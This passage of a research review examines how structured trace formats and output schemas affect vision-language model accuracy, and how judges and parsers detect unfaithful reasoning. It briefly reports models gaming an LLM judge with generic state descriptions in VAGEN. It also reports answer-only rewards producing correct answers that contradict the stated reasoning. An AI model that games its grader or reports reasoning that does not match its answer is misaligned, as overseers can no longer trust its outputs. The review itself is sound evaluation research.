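Liang and colleagues instead treat stable answers as a sign of faithfulness. They suggest that if explanations reflect a model's reasoning, changing the order should hardly affect the answer. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. A state can help produce the answer only if it comes first, so moving it to the end should change some answers. A model that gives the same answers in either order may not be using the text.

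Bourigault's schema puts `answer` last, which fits this evidence. The position of `derivation` is harder to defend because it comes after `state_1`. In the example of the block on the slope, the model has to write the acceleration of 4.9 m/s² before the calculation that gives it, so the calculation can justify the number but can't help produce it. Moving `derivation` before `state_1` would be an easy change to test.

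### Right answers from wrong states

After State Realization Tuning, the answers to the chart questions followed from the stated values more than 99% of the time, but 8% to 19% of the states, depending on the model, contained at least one wrong value.

A wrong state doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. One of the line charts has values of 37 and 40, and the question asks which is larger. The model with answer-only training called them equal, while the state-first model wrote "37, 40" and correctly chose the second. Suppose it had misread them as 36 and 41:

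| Question | Answer from 37 and 40 | Answer from 36 and 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Which is larger? | The second | The second |
| What is the sum? | 77 | 77 |
| What is the difference? | 3 | 5 |

Both values are wrong, but only the question about the difference would get a wrong answer. The comparison is correct under any misreading that keeps the second value larger, and the sum is correct because the two errors cancel. Checking the answers against the state would pass all three, including the wrong difference, because the misread values do give 41 − 36 = 5.

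In the actual tests, the models gave the right answer to 24–31% of the chart questions on which their state was wrong. By the same counts, 2.5–6.3% of their correct answers came with a wrong state. This second percentage is the closest equivalent to Bourigault's hidden inconsistency rate, and it is much lower than the rate for any model in Bourigault's table. But the models in these tests had been trained for the task, and each state contained only two numbers.

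The rate can be far higher when the question can be answered from a rough reading. In the ranking task, the model counts three groups of objects and names the one with the middle count. Molmo got all three counts right on 40% of these questions but answered 80% correctly. Its answers always followed from its counts, so half of its correct answers came with at least one wrong count.

After this kind of training, at most ten questions in each chart run had a correct state and a wrong answer, so nearly all the remaining errors began with a misreading. Someone trying to improve such a model would know to work on how it reads charts. But a checker without gold states could only compare the state with the answer, so it would find almost nothing to flag except in the three-value arithmetic, where the mismatches described earlier remained common.

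### Adding a prediction of what happens next

None of these tasks involves a change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained a VLM to act in simulated environments, where each action changes the scene and the model then receives a new image. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success instead of showing it correct outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with five formats, which differ in what the model writes before each action:

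- nothing
- free-form reasoning
- a description of the current state, then reasoning
- reasoning, then a prediction of the next state
- a description of the current state, then reasoning, then a prediction

The five tasks are pushing a box to a target on a grid (Sokoban), crossing a grid without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), finding an object in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and writing code that reproduces a picture. The scores are success rates, except for the picture task, where they measure similarity to the original.

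| Format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Home | Robot arm | Picture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Free-form reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Current state | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Both states | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Writing both states gave the best overall result, ahead of free-form reasoning by 0.09. This supports Bourigault's choice to ask for the scene both before and after a change, but about half of the lead comes from the drawer task, which the robot arm never completed with free-form reasoning and completed 88% of the time with both states. Every score for a single arm skill is a multiple of one eighth, so each may come from as few as eight trials.

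The 0.00 for describing only the current state is also odd, because that format includes reasoning, and free-form reasoning alone scored 0.66 on the same task. The researchers suggest that a single component can hurt when the model's existing knowledge doesn't fit the task. A failed training run could also explain the score. With the robot arm task excluded, the four formats that include some writing average between 0.64 and 0.72, a much smaller spread.

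The benefit of prediction may come partly from what the model learns about the environment by having to predict. It may not come from the model predicting a bad result and choosing another action, because in the prompts' examples the reasoning chooses the moves before the prediction begins. The model could still choose a different action before writing it, though.

The format of the state also mattered. When the model had to write both states as a dictionary of coordinates instead of ordinary sentences, its success rate fell from 0.61 to 0.28 in Sokoban and from 0.71 to 0.63 in FrozenLake. Coordinates did slightly better on the robot arm (0.94 against 0.91), but in that task the prompt listed the object positions. A small model that has to estimate coordinates from an image gets many of them wrong, and a JSON `state_0` may have the same problem.

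VAGEN also tested rewarding the model for accurate states. An LLM judge compared each description and prediction with the true state of the environment, and a new method assigned credit to individual turns. Together, these two changes raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.82. In some cases, though, the model learned to write generic descriptions that the judge accepted even though they contained little about the particular scene.

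### When the model lists the evidence and ignores it

Writing down the right facts doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions like "What color is the car?" about photographs containing several cars of different colours. They counted an answer as correct if it listed the possibilities or asked which car the question meant. The table gives the share of responses that committed to a single answer instead.

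| Model | Question only | Told to list the candidates first | Candidates marked in the image | Marked, plus steps to inspect, judge and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

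Listing the cars first is a way of writing the state before the answer, and it helped every model. But four of the five still named a single colour in about half or more of their responses. Also telling the models to judge whether the candidates left only one possible answer, and to decide accordingly, reduced the rate to 12% or less. The models still answered normally when the photograph contained only one candidate.

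Some of the improvement may have come from the added steps indicating what kind of answer the researchers wanted, rather than from better reasoning. A person who asks about "the car" may well mean the most prominent one, and the original question includes no instruction to ask for clarification.

Dai and colleagues turned this procedure into a general prompt called State-Relevance-Target. The model first extracts the relevant state, then checks which relations bear on the decision, and then gives only an answer that the evidence supports. They tested the prompt on VPAC-Bench, a set of photographs in which the model has to identify the stage of an activity, such as whether a tool has touched an object yet. In the four main groups of photographs, the five models averaged 40.3% with an ordinary prompt and 40.8% with State-Relevance-Target. The best of five chain-of-thought prompts in each group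 averaged 46.6%.

The three-part structure wasn't clearly better than asking for evidence. On photographs of physical changes, three of the models averaged 46.1% with the full prompt and 51.1% when asked only for visual evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate true-or-false test about spatial relations, the full procedure raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 44% to 87%, but asking for evidence raised it to 86%. Since guessing would score about 50%, the 44% suggests that something other than poor vision lowered Gemini's score under the ordinary prompt.

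Accuracy improved greatly only when the researchers told the model which two neighbouring stages the photograph lay between and what evidence separates them, which raised the average to 73.4%. Part of this gain comes from having only two options left, but in all four groups, describing the evidence added at least 21 points beyond naming the two stages. Describing the evidence for the wrong pair led to worse results than the general prompt. When three of the models had to pick the pair themselves, they were right 35–62% of the time, and their final accuracy was hardly better than with the general prompt.

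State Realization Tuning avoids this difficulty because its questions and training examples make clear which facts belong in the state. With Bourigault's schema, the model has to select the facts relevant to a new scene. Guidance can also reduce accuracy when a question is already easy. On photographs of drawing and craft work, the models were right 79.2% of the time when given only the two possible stages, but 42.9% of the time when also given the correct description of the evidence.

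## What does a fixed schema cost compared with free-form reasoning?

Bourigault asked Claude Opus 4.7 the same questions with and without the trace. Opus answered 73.2% of them correctly when it wrote a trace and 31.4% when it gave only the answer. The comparison did not include free-form reasoning, the usual alternative.

The answer-only prompt asks for a JSON object containing only the final answer. This removes both the trace and any chance to reason in writing, so the 42-point gap may have little to do with the trace's fields. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested GPT-4o on hard maths problems in several formats. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with answer-only JSON, 58.7% when the JSON also had a reasoning field, and 56.3% with free-form reasoning. Adding the field raised GPT-4o's score by almost exactly as much as the trace raised Opus's, but the result was hardly better than free-form reasoning.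 Two Claude models in the same test lost nothing with answer-only JSON, so GPT-4o's scores don't establish what caused the gap for Opus.

The missing quantity is the format cost:

format cost = (accuracy with free-form output) − (accuracy with the required format)

Bourigault measured only the second term, so the trace's net effect on the model is unknown. The fields could help the model more than they hinder it.

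Opus's answer changed on 84% of the questions when it wrote a trace, which Bourigault takes as a sign that the trace prompt substantially alters the model's reasoning. If the answers really changed that often, Opus gave the same correct answer both times on at most 16% of the questions. It answered 31.4% correctly without a trace, so at least 15.4% of all the questions, or about half of those it had answered correctly, must have gone from right to wrong when it wrote one. The loss could be smaller, because the comparison may have counted differences in wording, such as "4.9" and "4.9 m/s²", as changed answers.

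Since the schema changes the models' answers this much, it may also change their mistakes. The hidden inconsistency rates of 18% to 42% were measured under this schema, and the same models might describe the scenes more or less accurately in prose.

### The early dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how much required output formats reduce accuracy. It used text questions and models that are now old, and its formats had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell, and it usually fell further with stricter formats. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when told to use JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also prescribed the fields.

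Some of the losses had simple causes. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt prescribed the fields, but about 60% of its JSON outputs on those problems had parsing errors. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat prose. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better in JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted answers.

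Kurt, whose company makes software for structured output, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama-3-8B with fuller prompts, and structured output scored one to four points higher than unstructured output. In the word puzzle, however, the prompt behind the "unstructured" score of 73% also requested JSON. The two conditions differed only in whether software enforced the format, so this result doesn't show how replacing prose with JSON affects the score.

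Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more carefully in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o eight text tasks, asked for the same two pieces of content in every format, and varied the wording of the instructions. They found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. The 48 cases are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance levels.

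One of the few exceptions is the task most like a state-transition trace, in which the model receives an initial arrangement of objects and a series of swaps and must work out the final arrangement. JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this task from 99.2% to 96.5%. The drop is small, and with 24 comparisons, one or two would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. The null results don't prove that format is harmless either, because even an eight-point difference was not statistically significant on a test about running computer systems, where JSON scored higher than prose.

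### Does asking for JSON do the damage, or enforcing it?

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities. Constrained decoding rules out every token that would break the format:

p′(token) ∝ p(token) × v(token)

Here v is 1 if the token fits the format and 0 if it doesn't. The output is then valid JSON unless it reaches the length limit, but the model may have to continue with text it would otherwise rarely generate.

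In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by using the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models on JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Across three reasoning tests, the six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy with free-form output, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. The request therefore caused 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy did not rise.

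Asking for a format may lower accuracy by shortening the reasoning. In the open-weight models, 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-form ones. About a quarter of correct free-form answers became wrong in the required format, most often when the format made the output much shorter or longer.

Most of the closed models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when asked for a format in the prompt, and GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on logic puzzles in JSON. But enforcing XML lowered its maths score by 59 points. It sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." where the answer belonged.

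Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the cause, using 200 GSM8K problems:

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request helped two of the models but lowered the third's score by 3.4 points, and enforcement lowered Llama's score by another 25.3 points. Qwen3-8B, which appears in both studies, gained four points from a JSON request on Verma's school problems and lost nine on the competition problems that Lee and colleagues used. The harder problems need more working, so a request that shortens it could do more harm there. The studies also used different prompts and software, which may explain part of the difference.

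For Bourigault's trace, the effect of asking for a format matters more than the effect of enforcing it during decoding. The prompt asks for JSON, and the paper describes a schema check after the model has finished but no constrained decoding.

### Why did Claude Haiku 4.5 lose nothing in one study and 36 points in another?

Fan's most detailed schema required the model to state its understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, a series of steps with a verification of each, and the final answer. With this schema, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on the hardest level of a competition maths test. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model. The table compares their result with several of Fan's.

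| Problems | Format | Free-form | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, all levels (Lee and colleagues) | Reasoning and answer | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| School maths (Fan) | Heavy schema | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Competition maths, hardest level (Fan) | One reasoning field and answer | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Competition maths, hardest level (Fan) | Heavy schema, limit of 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Competition maths, hardest level (Fan) | Heavy schema, limit of 8,192 tokens | 88.7% | 84.0% |

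Haiku handled hard problems in a short schema and easy problems in a long one, but its outputs were too long on hard problems in a long schema. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its responses hit the limit, and almost all of those were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens recovered 87% of the loss.

A token limit can have the same effect without a schema. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits and otherwise identical settings. The model scored 51.6% with 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024.

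Running out of space doesn't explain every loss. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with Fan's heavy schema although none of its responses reached the limit, and a larger limit didn't help. To find out whether the detailed instructions were to blame, Fan also asked for the same content in prose. This splits the format cost into two parts:

free-form − JSON = (free-form − detailed prose) + (detailed prose − JSON)

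For GPT-4o-mini, 8.6 of the 28.0 points came from the detailed instructions and 19.4 from writing the content as JSON. For Haiku, the corresponding figures were 8.0 and 28.2 points, but the 28.2 includes the responses that ran out of space.

The size of the schema also seems to matter when a model has to track a changing state. In the study by Tam and colleagues, a two-field JSON format lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on shuffled-object questions by about one point. Fan's larger schema lowered the same model's score by 24 points on a similar test with seven objects.

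Fan's explanation is that a model needs spare capacity to reason and keep to a format at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free form and 88.7% with the heavy schema, so by this account it had spare capacity. But Haiku was just as accurate as Sonnet in free form, so accuracy alone doesn't show which model has more spare capacity. Solution length is a better indication. On problems both models solved, the median free-form solution was 94 tokens for Sonnet and 665 for Haiku.

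The heavy schema may sometimes lower Sonnet's accuracy too. When Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Its scores in the other formats had hardly changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. But if a change in the service lowered only the heavy-schema score, the schema's accuracy penalty had grown by about 30 points for anyone using the service at the time.

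Even Opus 4.7 may lose some accuracy on difficult problems. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. Ten answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance.

Like the heavy schema, Bourigault's template is nested and has about 20 kinds of entry, but its questions are easier and it asks for a derivation of no more than three sentences. The closed models had a limit of 2,048 tokens, the same as Haiku's. A trace for the block on the slope needs only a few hundred tokens, so few traces probably ran out of space. Any that did would mostly have lowered the accuracy figures, because a trace that stops early doesn't reach `answer`, the last field. Bourigault's released files include the share of outputs that a program could parse, which would help to show how many traces were cut off.

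### Do the same costs apply to questions about images?

Evidence from images is scarce. The closest result is from VAGEN, where writing states as coordinates instead of sentences cut a small VLM's success at a box-pushing game by more than half. Both formats required the model to describe the states.

*Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) tested whether models could turn images of plants into JSON settings for a simulator. At most 3.76% of the outputs had syntax errors, but valid syntax did not reliably indicate accurate content. The setup that gave the best-looking plants still produced broken JSON 1.07% of the time. The paper also cites a finding by Iwanowski and Gahbler that forcing a structure on models that locate objects in images can make them invent objects to fit it. The `objects` list in a trace could have the same effect.

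Researchers could measure the cost of the trace directly by giving a VLM Bourigault's questions in four ways:

- free-form reasoning, then an answer
- a prose description of the initial state, the transition and the resulting state, then an answer
- the JSON trace
- free-form reasoning, then the JSON trace

All four conditions would need the same high token limit. The second condition is Fan's prose control, which would separate the effect of describing the scene from the effect of JSON. A test with 194 questions would be too small to detect a modest drop in accuracy. Changing the format altered whether Opus was right on about 10% of the AIME problems. At that rate, the margin of error would be about ±4.5 points, nearly as large as the loss Fan measured for Opus.

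### Reasoning first and filling in the fields afterwards

A model can avoid much of the cost by reasoning in prose and then copying the result into the required format. Fan tested this with a single prompt that has a thinking phase followed by a formatting phase. The last column is the share of the loss that the delay recovered:

| Model | Free-form | JSON while reasoning | Reasoning, then JSON | Loss recovered |
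|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% | More than 100% |

GPT-4o did better with the two-phase prompt than with free-form reasoning, possibly because the prompt gave it clearer instructions. If Fan's scoring program found no answer in the JSON, it took the last number in the text, so a response could count as correct without a complete set of fields to audit.

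Lee and colleagues used two calls, the first to get a free-form answer and the second to put it in the required format. Compared with formatting in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. The second call adds delay and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose using a single call in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and constrained decoding applies only after that.

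The drawback is that the fields become a summary of reasoning that has already finished. Suppose a model writes that the forces push the block uphill, then a few lines later writes that the block gains speed downhill at 4.9 m/s², without correcting the contradiction. When it fills in the trace, it may put "down the slope" in both `transition` and `state_1`. The fields then agree with each other and with the gold answer, and the contradiction appears only in the prose, which the verifier doesn't check.

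A drop in the hidden inconsistency rate after such a change would therefore be ambiguous. The model might have reasoned better without the fixed format, or it might have made the same mistakes and left them out of the fields. Grading the prose as well as the fields would help distinguish the two.

Because the model answers before it fills in the fields, editing them would reveal little about how it reached the answer. Filling them in later may still help a planning program, since the model may describe the scene more accurately once it has finished reasoning.

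Keeping the prose next to the trace preserves the evidence. A tester can also withhold the image from the second call, so that the model has to rely on the prose to describe the scene. The model could still obscure a contradiction, but it couldn't replace a misread angle with a new reading from the diagram.

Many current models reason privately before they write any output. When Fan turned on this feature for Opus, the JSON score on AIME rose from 91.0% to 94.7%, and Fan reports that the accuracy lost to the format fell from 5.3 to 2.3 points. A trace from such a model may be a summary of reasoning it has already done, even if the tester never asked for a summary.

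### What the fields leave no room for

A format can help when its parts suit the problem. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) studied text questions about cause and effect. A CPDAG is a diagram that uses arrows for causal directions the evidence settles and plain lines for those it leaves open. The paper's structured method raised Qwen3.5-27B's F1 score on "yes" answers from 77.5% to 86.5%, while a two-call version in prose scored 67.6%.

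Bourigault's fields suit a block on a slope better than they suit some of the other problem families. The schema requires a `forces` entry even for a circuit or a lens, and it allows only spatial relations, but the important fact about two resistors may be that they are in series. A balanced lever has no change to describe, but the model still has to fill in a transition and a predicted change. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* gives a more extreme example, in which a program asks for the contents of a receipt and the user uploads a picture of an elephant. A model answering in prose can point out that the picture isn't a receipt, but it can't do so in a format that only has fields for a shop's name and prices.

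The fields also push a model to choose one value when it isn't sure. If an arrow in a diagram is blurred, a model reasoning in prose can say that it might point left or right and work through both cases, but the `direction` field expects a single value. Bourigault's verifier can abstain when a scene is underspecified, while the model can only use the template's list of assumptions to express its doubt. Allowing "unknown" as a value would fix this, as long as the scoring also recorded how often each model used it, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by always answering "unknown".

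Free-form reasoning gives a model room to express doubt, but it doesn't guarantee caution either. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that chain of thought makes VLMs overconfident.

Revising an earlier statement is also harder in a trace. A model writes JSON from top to bottom and can't change a field it has already written. If it enters 60° in `state_0` and then derives 30°, it can keep the wrong angle and get a wrong answer, or give the right answer and contradict `state_0`. The second choice raises the hidden inconsistency rate, although in prose the model could have corrected itself. Some of the failures in Bourigault's table may therefore be corrections that the schema had no field for. A `corrections` field after the derivation would let the verifier distinguish them from errors that the model did not detect.

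Early commitment can happen in free-form output too. Lee and colleagues found that Nemotron 3 Nano often began logic puzzles by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and then built on its mistakes. The JSON format's reasoning field made the model work through the clues in order and improved its score. Bourigault's trace, however, starts with `state_0`, a kind of table that the model fills in before any reasoning.

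### Does the same schema make models comparable?

Giving every model the same fields makes traces easier to compare, but a format that lowers one model's score more than another's can change their ranking or widen the gap between them. In Verma's tests, Llama-3.1-8B was 10 points ahead of gpt-oss-20b in free form and 20 points behind it with enforced JSON. On Fan's hard problems, Sonnet and Haiku were within a point of each other in free form and 36 points apart with the heavy schema.

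Output format can affect some models more than others, even when no answer is wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked 44 models to make open-ended choices, such as naming a tree, in prose and in formats like JSON. The formatted answers were more conventional on average, but the shift was clear for only six of the models. All six moved towards the most common answers, and the models with the most distinctive choices in prose moved furthest.

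Bourigault's three open models may have been at a similar disadvantage, since Lee and colleagues found that format requirements reduced accuracy more in open models than in most closed ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden inconsistency rate of 42%, compared with 18% for Opus, could therefore reflect trouble with the format as well as with physics. Adjusting each model's score for its accuracy loss wouldn't correct for this, because that loss doesn't count cases where a model answers correctly but fills in a field badly. A fairer comparison would have people grade each model's descriptions of the same scenes in prose and in JSON, and check whether the gap between the models stays the same.

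## Can the same failures be found in free-form reasoning?

A test-maker can also let a VLM reason in ordinary prose and look for errors afterwards. A judge can grade the prose step by step, or a parser can turn it into structured steps for a program to check. The test-maker can also ask the model separate questions about parts of the problem. These methods avoid some of the accuracy loss caused by requiring a schema, but each misses certain kinds of errors.

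### Judges that grade the prose

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, used one VLM to grade the reasoning of others. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first writes a detailed description of the image. It then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each step as perception, if it makes a claim about the image, or as reasoning. It marks only the perception steps as faithful or unfaithful to the image:

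unfaithful perception rate = (perception steps that misdescribe the image) / (all perception steps)

For the block on the slope, "the angle is 30°" is a perception step. "So the acceleration is g sin θ" is a reasoning step, which the judge doesn't grade.

ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an unfaithful perception rate of 8.4% on the MMVP benchmark, 13.4% on MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench. These rates are shares of steps, whereas Bourigault's hidden inconsistency rate is a share of whole traces. If errors were independent, reasoning with three perception steps would contain at least one misdescription about 35% of the time at a rate of 13.4% per step.

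Unlike Bourigault's verifier, this judge receives the image, so it could catch a block misread as 3 kg even without a gold state.

The judge's own errors in reading images limit how well this works. Uppaal and colleagues compared its labels with those of two human annotators, both coauthors of the paper, on 300 answers. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of perception steps and 0.69 for the number of unfaithful ones. They treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable, but the correlation for unfaithful steps was only 0.56 on questions from ScienceQA, one of Bourigault's sources. Because they compared counts, the judge could flag different steps from the annotators and still match their totals.

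The results on MMVP suggest that the judge may miss some errors. MMVP questions mainly test perception, and ThinkLite-VL answered 65% of them wrong. In the human comparison, a typical answer contained about three perception steps. If that also holds for MMVP, a flag rate of 8.4% of perception steps means that at most about 28% of the answers contained a flagged step, so more than half of the wrong answers contained none. Either the model described those images correctly and then reasoned badly, or the judge overlooked the same details as the model.

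Uppaal and colleagues also used the method to correct reasoning as the model wrote it. Another Claude model flagged misdescriptions, and ThinkLite-VL rewrote each flagged step up to three times, which fixed 60% of the 5,532 flagged steps. On HallusionBench, the unfaithful perception rate fell to 7.9% and accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%. The Claude model that flagged the steps agreed almost completely with the one that measured the improvement, so the measurement wouldn't reveal errors that both models missed.

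#### Comparing the conclusion with the answer

A judge can also check whether the final answer follows from the reasoning text, without using the image. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge that did not see the gold answer extract the conclusion of a VLM's reasoning and compare it with the stated answer. In one case, a model measured a line against a ruler, concluded that it was "approximately 5 cm long" and answered 4.

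The researchers checked the judge by hand on 100 randomly chosen outputs, 20 from each of five benchmarks. Its recall was over 85% and its precision over 90%. Most outputs are consistent, so the sample probably contained only 10 or 20 real mismatches. If the judge found 17 of 20 mismatches, its true recall could be from about 60% to 97%.

Based on the paper's averages over the five benchmarks, the share of correct answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning ranged from 2.2% for Perception-R1 to 10.3% for Vision-G1. Excluding contradictory answers changed the ranking of the models, moving NoisyRollout from fifth of 11 in ordinary accuracy to second. Bourigault's trace measures, by contrast, left the order of the models unchanged.

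The test is narrow. It misses consistent misreadings, and it also passes a model that contradicts itself halfway through its reasoning, as long as its last conclusion matches its answer.

Jia and colleagues also used a judge to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training problem, they collected eight attempts and kept the correct ones. If there were more than three, a language model listed the steps those attempts had in common. This list, or rubric, had three or four items on average. During reinforcement learning, the reward combined the correctness of the answer with the share of rubric items that the reasoning satisfied:

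reward = λ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × (share of rubric items satisfied)

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and consistent with the reasoning | Share of correct answers that contradict the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 45.2% | 7.7% |
| Reward for the answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% | 12.4% |
| Answer and a judge without a rubric | 53.1% | 49.4% | 6.9% |
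| Answer and a judge with a rubric | 55.3% | 53.2% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the answer made the model more accurate but also made its correct answers more likely to contradict its reasoning. Adding the rubric improved both measures. The judge increased the time per training step by about 40%. Because the rubrics come from the model's own attempts, a mistake shared by most of them could become a requirement, although the language model is prompted to leave out false calculations.

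#### Comparing prose with known differences

*SPD-Faith Bench* tests free-form reasoning on controlled image pairs. Its 3,000 pairs were made by recolouring, removing or moving objects in photographs, so the correct list of differences is known for each pair and serves as a gold state.

The contradiction rates quoted earlier come from asking a model whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. Unlike GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Haiku, several open models contradicted themselves less often on harder pairs. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones. This is probably because a model that misses a small change consistently answers that the pictures are the same, so both its answers are wrong but they don't contradict each other.

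Pairs with two to five differences test whether models describe the changes correctly. GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models on this test, noticed that something had changed in 92.5% of the pairs, but its explanations scored only 58.3 out of 100 for agreement with the real changes. The paper calls this "seeing but lying". Part of the gap may arise simply because noticing a change is easier than correctly naming up to five.

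### Adding the structure afterwards

Zhong and colleagues' verifier for text problems, described earlier, translates a solution into four types of step: assumptions, calculations, deductions and conclusions. A program checks the calculations, and an LLM judge checks each deduction given only its premises and rule of inference.

On school maths problems, this verifier accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. Those error rates would distort an estimate of hidden inconsistency. If 20 of 100 correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, the verifier would flag about 18 of those 20 and about 9 of the 80 sound ones. The measured rate would then be about 27% instead of 20%, and about a third of the flags would be wrong.

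How much the program can check depends on the subject. Without an LLM judge, it handled 81% of the calculation checks in competition maths but 3% in puzzles about family relationships.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to much longer reasoning. It studies Qwen3-8B on three kinds of text puzzle: logic grids, making 24 from four numbers, and planning a series of actions. A language model, the parser, labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis or rejecting one. It also records the step's content in a fixed vocabulary, so "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry.

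A conventional program then applies these operations in order and builds a tree of everything the model has established. The program has the puzzle's rules, so it can check whether a new result is compatible with the earlier ones. In one logic puzzle, the model assumed something at step 66 and contradicted it at step 90. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, missed the contradiction and instead flagged step 112, where the model correctly withdrew the assumption.

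Four researchers reviewed steps flagged by several methods. They confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged, compared with 9% of the steps flagged by the process reward model and 11% of those flagged based on the model's uncertainty about wording. ARBOR flagged 80% of the unsupported deductions and wrong steps that the reviewers confirmed, while the other two methods each flagged about a tenth. These recall figures cover only errors that at least one method found.

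ARBOR was less reliable on other failures. The reviewers confirmed only 32% of its flags for abandoning a line of reasoning too early. It also works only on puzzles with a finite number of possibilities and answers that a program can check. A question about a photograph rarely meets those conditions, though a generated scene with a gold state might.

### When the parser makes the mistake

Suppose a VLM writes, "If the slope were 60°, the acceleration would be 8.5 m/s². But it is 30°, so the acceleration is 4.9." The reasoning is correct, but if the parser misses the "if", it records two accelerations for the same block and the program reports a false contradiction.

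A parser can also hide a real error. If the model writes that the normal force points into the slope, a parser biased toward ordinary physics may record it as pointing away from the slope. The program then checks the corrected version and finds no error.

Both kinds of mistake can make later, correct steps look inconsistent, because ARBOR's program applies each step to the tree built from the previous ones. Li and colleagues report that the parser was right on at least 89% of steps in every task, but they did not count differences they considered harmless to the program as errors. On a stricter measure, which requires the recorded content to match the reference exactly, the parser scored between 78% and 85%. They measured both scores on the examples they had used to develop the parser, so accuracy on new examples may be lower.

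The reasoning traces in their reference set averaged about 390 steps. Even by the forgiving measure, the parser would mislabel roughly 20 to 40 steps in each. Most of these mistakes apparently don't cause false alarms, or the reviewers would have rejected far more than 22% of the flags for unsupported deductions. But when the researchers looked into 12 flags that one reviewer had rejected, they traced three to the parser. In one, the parser had recorded an illustration as a derived result, much like the 60° slope above.

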